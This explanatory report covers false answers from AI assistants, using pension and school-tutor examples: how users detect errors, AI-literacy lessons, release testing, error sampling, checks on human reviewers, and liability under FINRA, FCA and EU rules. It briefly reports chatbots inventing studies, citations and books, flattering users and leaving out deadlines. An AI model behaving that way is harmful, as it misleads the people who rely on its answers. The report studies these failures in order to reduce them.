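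The most promising signal in their review is a description of where a tool tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions for AI-assisted tasks in three domains, and the participants became better at detecting errors and deciding when to rely on the AI. For a pension assistant, the description might be that it often leaves out deadlines. Maria would then know to check for a missing deadline even when nothing in the answer seems odd. This matters because omissions were the most common failure in Saturn's test.

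Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for such descriptions limited and note that no study they reviewed compared risky and less risky subjects in the same experiment. Nobody therefore knows whether people would examine an answer more carefully just because it contained a tax figure.

### Making people think first

Another approach, which researchers call cognitive forcing, adds a step before the user sees the AI's answer. A tool can require users to commit to their own answer first, or hide its advice until they ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on decisions about nutrition, where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. They measured how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their final decisions were. Both measures are necessary because a design that makes people disagree more often without improving their decisions only increases distrust.

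Answering first does not protect people by itself. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered the questions before talking to an adviser, and many still gave up correct answers. Answering first helps mainly when people know something about the question. If Daniel had to use his teacher's page to write down why the strike ended, he would have the empty strike fund in mind when he read the chatbot's claim that the owners gave in. A guess at her employer's match would not help Maria judge whether 8% was wrong.

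The extra step also takes time on every question, including those the tool gets right. Suppose it takes 30 seconds and leads people to catch one in five of the errors they would otherwise have accepted (both numbers are invented). With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, users would spend an extra 50 minutes on 100 questions and catch one more error. Limiting the step to answers people are about to act on would not change the time spent per error caught, but the errors caught would be more harmful.

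People may also dislike the interruption. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing cars in which participants found an AI search tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. An operator that judged designs by customer ratings could easily remove a useful delay. None of the studies described here measures how much time such a delay adds, or how it affects satisfaction, when people use a pension assistant or a homework tutor.

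### Programmes that schools already run

A growing number of American public schools that first tried to ban AI now use it in class, partly so that pupils can see its mistakes. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor asked an AI tool for a world map, and it labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The district's course for older pupils warns that chatbots make up studies and tells pupils to verify any fact they use in classwork. Utah has trained more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in its public schools, in a programme that covers hallucinations.

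Some ready-made teaching materials are also available. In one lesson from *Introduction to AI for Students* by AI for Education, the organisation that advised Charleston, pupils design a test that makes a chatbot hallucinate and then fact-check its answers. The University of Washington (2025) has developed a puzzle game in which children try to guide an AI system to the right solution. More than 100 pupils tried it at a university event.

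Figures for teachers trained and pupils reached do not show whether these programmes work. The map also shows a kind of error that is unusually easy to spot. Anyone who can spell Egypt will notice "Sopth", whereas a false date in a fluent paragraph looks like any other date. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, a study that did not involve chatbots, suggests that meeting some obvious nonsense may make children more alert to subtler falsehoods later, rather than leading them to conclude that tidy answers are safe.

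### Lessons that researchers have tested

Li, Liu and colleagues observed their 19 students before and after a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on why models hallucinate, why they flatter users and how to check an answer. For the questions on current events, the number of students who used something other than a chatbot without web access rose from 11 to 18. Of the nine students who had made mistakes before the lesson, eight got everything right afterward.

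The lesson had less effect when students had to find ten links for a debate. Seven students submitted at least one nonexistent source before the lesson, and four did so afterwards. Three of those four had checked their answers about current events, so they knew how to check information but did not always do it.

Checking ten links is tedious, which may explain part of the difference, but feedback may explain more. After the first round of current-events questions, the class went over the right answers, and students discovered that the chatbot had misled them. One wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me." But nobody told the students which of their links were false. Feedback had a similar effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The classroom study had no comparison group, however, and its second round of current-events questions was shorter and came straight after the lesson.

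*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The French study analysed data from 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 formed a comparison group. Two days after the workshop, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

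| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The two groups did not differ reliably on complete prompts, so the workshop did not simply make pupils reject everything. The groups differed greatly in follow-up questions (0.8 standard deviations) and modestly in final scores. But which classes attended depended on timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

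A follow-up question also goes back to the same chatbot. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded fact-checking against other sources, so their results show only that questioning improved. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru titled "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". The evidence that a short lesson helps pupils reject false answers is therefore mixed.

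### Children who met planted errors

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. A separate model graded each child's instructions for clarity, precision and coherence. If any grade was low, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but was wrong. The errors stopped once the instructions no longer received a low grade.

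The 39 older participants took surveys before and after the workshops. Self-reported awareness of hallucinations rose by 1.27 standard deviations among those aged 10 to 13 and by 1.18 among those aged 14 to 18. These are large increases, but the study had no control group, and the survey asked children whether they fact-check, not whether they had done so. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI barely correlated with their scores (0.01), so self-reports may be a poor guide to behaviour.

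The children's own designs give another reason for caution. The middle-school pupils set their chatbots' confidence at 2.6 out of 3 on average, even though the workshops had covered hallucinations. Five of the 34 hobby chatbots they built gave wrong answers on purpose. A pupil who built one of these five called both of his or her chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do", a standard that a tool can meet without being accurate.

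The method may even have taught some children a false lesson. One child added the rule "always double-check information" and said it helped a lot. Clearer instructions did switch off the planted errors in this software. But telling an ordinary chatbot to double-check gives it no new source to check against, and a child who relies on that instruction may stop checking its answers.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a version for younger children in which the teacher decides when to insert errors. A child talks to an AI version of a toy, and the class checks its replies against the reading material. The exercise teaches the checking step that Clerc and colleagues left out, and the teacher can correct anyone who misses an error.

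None of the studies described here measured whether people still checked answers more than two days after a lesson. For retail investors, there is not even a two-day test. Ross and colleagues questioned people again ten days after a chatbot had corrected a financial misconception, but they measured whether the belief had changed, not whether people had begun to check chatbots' answers.

### What a pension assistant and a school tutor should display

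Suppose a bank runs Maria's pension scheme and the assistant that answers questions about it, and Daniel's school gives him a tutor that can search his class materials. Nobody has tested the screens below, which combine the better-supported signals with what is known about each tool's likely errors.

| | Bank's pension assistant | School's tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Nothing, because a guess would not help Maria | A box for Daniel's own explanation of why the strike ended |
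| With the answer | The handbook's sentence on the match and the 60-day deadline, with the handbook's date | The line about the strike fund from his teacher's page |
| Known weakness | "This assistant sometimes leaves out deadlines. Check the one below." | "This tutor sometimes invents books. Find the title and author in the library catalogue." |
| If the documents don't cover the question | "The handbook does not answer this", with a button to ask a member of staff | "Your class materials do not answer this", with a button to ask the teacher |
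| Before or after the user acts | The match and deadline again, when she confirms her contribution | The correct answer, after he submits his work |

Showing the source sentence matters because few people open links. It also makes it easier to notice when an answer leaves out a deadline, provided the assistant has found the right passage. The warning about known weaknesses should be based on tests of that tool, and the operator should rewrite it when the model changes. If a tutor rarely invents books but often mixes up dates in tests, pupils who are warned about books will check the wrong thing.

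Neither screen should show a confidence percentage unless the operator has tested that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. Both can keep a general disclaimer, but the operator shouldn't count it as a safeguard. The bank's name on the screen may also make people less able to judge the answers. Blanchard and colleagues raise this possibility and note that researchers have hardly studied it.

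The bank could test whether its screen works by recruiting volunteers to make pension choices for an imaginary person, planting errors in some of the assistant's answers, and recording who opens the handbook, both on the first day and a month later. It would be unethical to plant false answers among those it gives real savers.

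## Checks before and after deployment, and who is responsible for a wrong answer

Software checks and users' doubts miss some false answers, so an organisation that offers a question-answering tool has to find out how many get through. It can test the tool before release and sample its answers afterwards. If someone loses money because of a wrong answer, their chance of recovering it depends largely on whose chatbot gave the answer.

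### A release procedure

The regulators discussed below recommend testing and monitoring but leave the details to each organisation. This table gives one possible procedure for a tool with a defined task.

| Step | Maria's pension assistant | Daniel's school tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted questions | The scheme's rules and deadlines, but not which fund to choose | Topics in the teacher's materials |
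| Build a test set from real questions | Members' past emails and calls, in their own words | Questions pupils have asked in class |
| Include questions that have no answer | "What will the match be in 2035?" | "Who was the youngest striker?", when no document records it |
| Repeat each question | Several runs, on different days | The same |
| Score errors by harm | A missed deadline counts far more than a wrong extension number | A false cause of the strike counts more than a misspelt name |
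| Set a threshold before testing | A limit for all errors and a stricter one for costly errors | The same |
| Review high-stakes answers | Staff approve answers about leaving the scheme | The teacher approves explanations of a new topic |
| Log and sample live answers | Staff mark 100 random answers a day | The teacher marks 20 a week |
| Retest after each change | New model, new handbook or new tax year | New model or new unit of the course |
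| Notify people who received a wrong answer | A letter with the right figure and what to do | A correction to each pupil and in the next lesson |

The first step is to decide which questions the tool may answer, because nobody can build a representative test for a tool that answers anything. This limit also keeps the tool from answering questions it shouldn't, such as whether Maria should move an old pension.

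Testing with real questions matters because people leave out facts, use the wrong terms and misread replies. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment with 1,298 members of the public. AI models on their own identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A provider that tests its assistant only on tidy questions written by its own staff could miss a similar gap. It should also watch some members use the assistant, and record both the assistant's answers and what the members decide.

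A test must include unanswerable questions to show whether the assistant guesses. The provider needs to know how often the assistant answers when it should decline, and how often it declines when the handbook has the answer.

Asking each question several times exposes errors that appear only some of the time. If an error appears in one answer out of ten, asking once misses it 90% of the time. Asking five times catches it 41% of the time, and asking 20 times catches it 88% of the time.

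Markers could score answers against a list of the figures, deadlines and warnings each one needs, as Saturn did, and then weight each failure by its probable cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one version of the assistant makes 42 errors in 10,000 answers, of which 40 cost the member £5 each and two cost £1,500 each. Another version makes only 16 errors, but six cost £1,500 each and ten cost £5 each. The first version costs members £3,200 in total, and the second costs them £9,050 despite making fewer errors.

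The provider should set the highest error rate it will accept before it sees any test results, because a team that has spent a year building a tool will find reasons to excuse a narrow failure. It should also ask its call centre staff the same questions, because an assistant that gets 1% wrong is still an improvement if the staff get 3% wrong.

### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the assistant answers 300 test questions without a single error. If its true error rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

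$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

An assistant that answers all 300 test questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it gives 10,000 answers a day, up to about 100 of them could be wrong. If users report 15% of the wrong answers, as learners did in the statistics experiment, up to about 85 a day would go unreported.

For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a good approximation.

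| Independent answers, none wrong | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The smaller samples matter even to a provider with 300 answers. If only 30 of its questions concern deadlines, the provider has shown only that the assistant gets fewer than about one deadline in ten wrong. Asking 60 questions five times each may also provide little more evidence than asking each question once, as with Saturn's repeated questions.

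The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones members ask. If members start asking about a new tax rule, the old result is little evidence of whether the tool's answers about it are correct.

Demanding a perfect score would also lead the provider to reject some very good tools. A tool with an error rate of only 0.1% would make at least one error in 300 answers about 26% of the time. A longer, fairer test could use 775 questions and allow up to three errors. The provider could still be 95% confident that a tool that passed had an error rate below about 1%, and a tool with a 0.1% error rate would pass 99% of the time.

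### Testing the human reviewers

Many organisations would respond to these figures by having a person check important answers. *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report to the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, warns that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms need to decide what that person is expected to do, what information they receive, when they can step in and how they record a challenge.

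A reviewer can miss errors even when all this is clear. She may check the answer against the same outdated handbook that misled the assistant, or fail to notice that the answer leaves out a deadline. Errors are also rare, so she has little reason to keep looking for them. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 100 answers a day sees about one error. She has even less reason to check carefully if her manager counts how many answers she clears an hour.

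Professional duty doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a Canadian case listed by Blanchard and colleagues, the judge ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit her files after she submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers know that opponents and judges will read their filings, which get more scrutiny than most answers about pensions.

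An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. A colleague alters some answers, mixes them with real ones and counts how many the reviewer catches. The software must hold back the altered answers even if the reviewer approves them, so that none reaches a member.

Suppose the provider plants 50 errors and the reviewer catches 40. Her catch rate is 80%, though with only 50 errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If she also finds 16 real errors that week, the provider can estimate how many she missed. With a catch rate of $c$, the number missed is about

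$$16 \times \frac{1-c}{c} = 16 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 4 .$$

This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If they were all absurd, almost any reviewer would score well. Suppose 25 of them were false figures, of which she caught 24, and 25 were missing deadlines, of which she caught 16. If four out of five real errors are omissions, her catch rate on real errors is closer to 70%, and she probably missed about seven.

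If the results show that a reviewer overlooks incorrect deadlines, a checklist and the relevant handbook page beside each answer might help her catch them. Regularly planting errors may also help, because she then knows there is something to find.

### Checking live answers and correcting mistakes

With 100 wrong answers a day and a reporting rate of 15%, the provider would receive 15 complaints. If it treated complaints as a count of errors, it would estimate its error rate at 0.15% instead of the true 1%. Complaints also come mostly from people who noticed something odd, so they underrepresent plausible errors.

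A random sample avoids both problems. If staff mark 100 live answers a day and the true error rate is 1%, they will find about 30 errors in a month's 3,000 answers. From that they could estimate an error rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. Staff should sample more heavily from subjects where a wrong answer is costly, because a month of random answers may include only a few about leaving the scheme.

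Sampling is possible only if the provider keeps records. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when. Without a record of the version, staff who find a wrong answer can't tell whether the current model would repeat it. The logs will contain details of members' finances, so the provider also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

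A good test result applies only to the version tested. *The Mills Review* points out that AI models update continuously rather than on a fixed release cycle, and that firms need to watch for drift after deployment. A rule change can also make a tool's answers wrong even if the software stays the same. If the employer cuts its matching contribution on 1 April, an answer that was correct on 31 March becomes false. The provider should rerun the questions about contributions that morning, before members start asking.

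When staff find an error, they can use the logs to identify everyone who received it. They need to find it quickly. If Maria's assistant leaves out the deadline on her first day and the provider discovers this within a fortnight, she still has 46 days to apply. If the provider discovers it in an annual audit, it can only send her a letter explaining what she has lost. The letter should state the wrong answer, the right one and what she needs to do, because she may not remember asking.

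### The rules for American brokers

FINRA's December 2025 report has a separate section on generative AI, which applies existing rules and creates no new ones. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so a firm has the same duties when it uses a chatbot as when it uses any other tool. Rule 3110, for example, requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business.

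Most of the section lists steps that firms "may want to consider", including formal approval before use, testing for accuracy and reliability, and regular human checks of outputs for errors. These steps overlap with much of the procedure above. But FINRA gives no acceptable error rate or sample size and doesn't suggest testing the reviewers, so a broker could follow every suggestion and still not know how often its assistant was wrong.

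FINRA also found that firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, with a focus on internal work. InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* (2024) describes updated guidance that requires firms to supervise chatbot messages to investors under the rule on communications with the public. According to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, a public-private partnership involving the US Treasury has published a framework for managing AI risk in financial services.

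### The UK's line between guidance and advice

In the UK, a saver's protection depends on what the tool is for. The FCA explained in March 2026 that people who ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about money are not receiving regulated advice. They can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman, which settles disputes with financial firms, or claim from the compensation scheme that covers customers of failed firms. A tool deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within" the FCA's remit, so its users could have a route to compensation.

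Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman also considers "advice" from unregulated AI platforms outside its remit, so consumers may have to look for another way to resolve a complaint.

Maria's position also depends on the type of pension she has, because occupational schemes come under the Pensions Regulator, not the FCA. Telling her what her employer will match is a statement of fact, but telling her to pay in the full 5% starts to look like a recommendation. Facts and recommendations are hard to keep separate in conversation. Insurance Journal (2026) reports Mills's view that personal recommendations by a chatbot could blur the distinction, and that continuous recommendations that adapt to the user may start to resemble regulated advice.

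In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for *The Mills Review*, only about two in five correctly identified the protection they would have when using AI tools for financial advice.

For the firms it does regulate, the FCA has chosen guidance over new rules. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. The guidance covers governance, operational resilience and the Consumer Duty, which already requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In the same week, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not press for a change in the law (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents and is addressed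 to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

These duties still apply when a regulated firm uses another company's model. *The Mills Review* states that firms remain responsible for outcomes in such cases.

Whether the FCA should regulate general chatbots is still under discussion. The Mills Review did not recommend extending the FCA's remit now, but it asked the FCA to start a short study, within three to six months, of the effect of general-purpose models that operate outside that remit (Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA has also urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer (EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Clearer notices would help people understand their rights, but disclaimers have done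 little to stop people relying on particular false answers.

### Schools and the EU AI Act

England's Department for Education has product safety standards for generative AI in schools, first published as "expectations" in January 2025. They cover areas including filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. An AI tutor can block harmful material and protect pupils' data and still give Daniel the false answer that the mill owners granted the pay rise. A school therefore needs to test the tool's accuracy on its own course. In the United States, much depends on the district. In Ohio, for instance, a 2025 law requires every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026.

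The EU AI Act affects both pension assistants and tutors, mainly through Article 50. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as a transparency rule that requires organisations to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 50 from 2 August 2026. Telling Daniel that he is talking to an AI system does not make its answers more accurate.

The Act sets heavier duties, including on accuracy and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide student admissions or evaluate what students have learned. An assistant that only answers questions would usually not count as high-risk, but a tutor that assesses Daniel's work and uses the result to choose his next lesson could. The high-risk duties originally had the same start date, but in November 2025 the European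 Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a school buying such a tutor should confirm which date applies.

### Why Air Canada had to pay

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows how an organisation can become liable for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, set out on another page of the same site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

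British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, as Blanchard and colleagues recount. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not. It awarded him about C$650 in damages.

His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it had not taken reasonable care over the statement, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Maria's case against her provider could follow the same steps. If the assistant told her that she had a year to apply for the match and the handbook said 60 days, she could show a false statement, reliance and a loss. The release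 procedure matters because a provider with test results, sampled logs and prompt corrections has evidence that it took reasonable care, while one that released the assistant untested has very little.

The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and a British court would apply its own law. It might also be harder to prove that Maria relied on the wrong answer if the assistant had shown her the correct handbook sentence beside it.

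According to Blanchard and colleagues, a disclaimer appears to give the provider limited protection, and an organisation that warns about errors usually also advertises its tool. Advertising carries its own risk, as when the US Federal Trade Commission fined DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence.

If Maria had asked a general chatbot instead, her claim would be much weaker, because no pension provider would have offered the answer as its own. A court might also doubt that it was reasonable to rely on a general tool for one employer's rules. She could still try to sue the developer, but without the Ombudsman's help.

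Daniel would have difficulty in either case. A lower mark is not a financial loss, so a claim like Moffatt's would probably fail even against his school's own tutor. His practical remedy is for a teacher to correct the error and mark him fairly.

### Would stricter duties help?

The main argument for stricter duties is that a provider can check an answer once for everybody. If 10,000 members each spent £3 worth of time in a day checking one answer, it would cost them £30,000 in total. Testing 300 questions might cost the provider £6,000, assuming £20 each. The provider also has the handbook and the expertise, while most members lack one or both.

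Stricter duties for general chatbots would also close a regulatory gap that regulated firms resent. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes an uneven playing field, in which a general AI service can shape people's financial choices without the obligations of a regulated firm. If a bank withholds a well-tested assistant because it fears liability, its customers may ask an untested chatbot instead. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose AI deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are real legal complications.

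The argument against holding chatbots to the legal standard of a human adviser is that their developers might block questions about money, which would leave many of the people affected with no help. Only 9% of UK adults receive financial advice in a year, according to figures cited in *The Mills Review*. FinTech Global's *AI financial advice gap* (2026) reports the view that consumers turn to AI "not out of recklessness, but out of necessity", because rising costs have priced millions out of traditional advice.

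Whether that would leave them better off depends on the question. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a right answer is worth £10 to the user, and a wrong one costs $L$ pounds. Compared with no help, the average answer is worth

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05\,L ,$$

which is positive as long as a mistake costs less than £190. Blocking questions about how a cash savings account works would hurt people on these figures. Blocking questions about whether to give up a guaranteed pension would protect them, unless they went on to decide with no information at all. A single rule for every question about money would therefore do harm at one end or the other.

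A duty to have a person approve every answer might also push a large provider out of the market, while duties to test, sample and correct answers are unlikely to. Suppose the provider's £6,000 test covers a month in which the assistant gives 300,000 answers. The test adds 2p to the cost of each answer. Having someone who earns £20 an hour spend two minutes on each answer would add 67p, and members would have to wait.

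Testing costs small organisations more per answer. A school whose AI tutor gives 6,000 answers a month would pay £1 an answer for the same test. *The Mills Review* says that small financial firms may also face higher relative costs for testing and governance. Schools that teach the same syllabus could share a test set, or the company that sells the tutor could build one and publish the results.

For tutoring, mandatory approval would also remove help at the times when pupils most need it. The supervised LearnLM trial had good results, but human tutors had to be present for every chat. If schools had to switch off unsupervised tools in the evening, pupils who get stuck with nobody at home to ask would lose more than those whose families can pay for a private tutor.

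Since April 2026, UK rules on "targeted support" have let regulated firms make suggestions to groups of consumers with similar circumstances, without the cost of individual advice. mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools* reports a call for the FCA either to police the boundary in unregulated AI tools or to relax the requirements on advisers so they can compete.

Developers of general chatbots could take on some duties without having to meet an adviser's standard. They could test their chatbots on the few hundred most common questions about pensions, tax and debt, and publish the error rates. Developers that keep users' conversation histories could also notify people who received an answer later found to be false. Someone who had stopped repaying a student loan after being told of an exemption that does not exist could then resume payments before the penalties grew.
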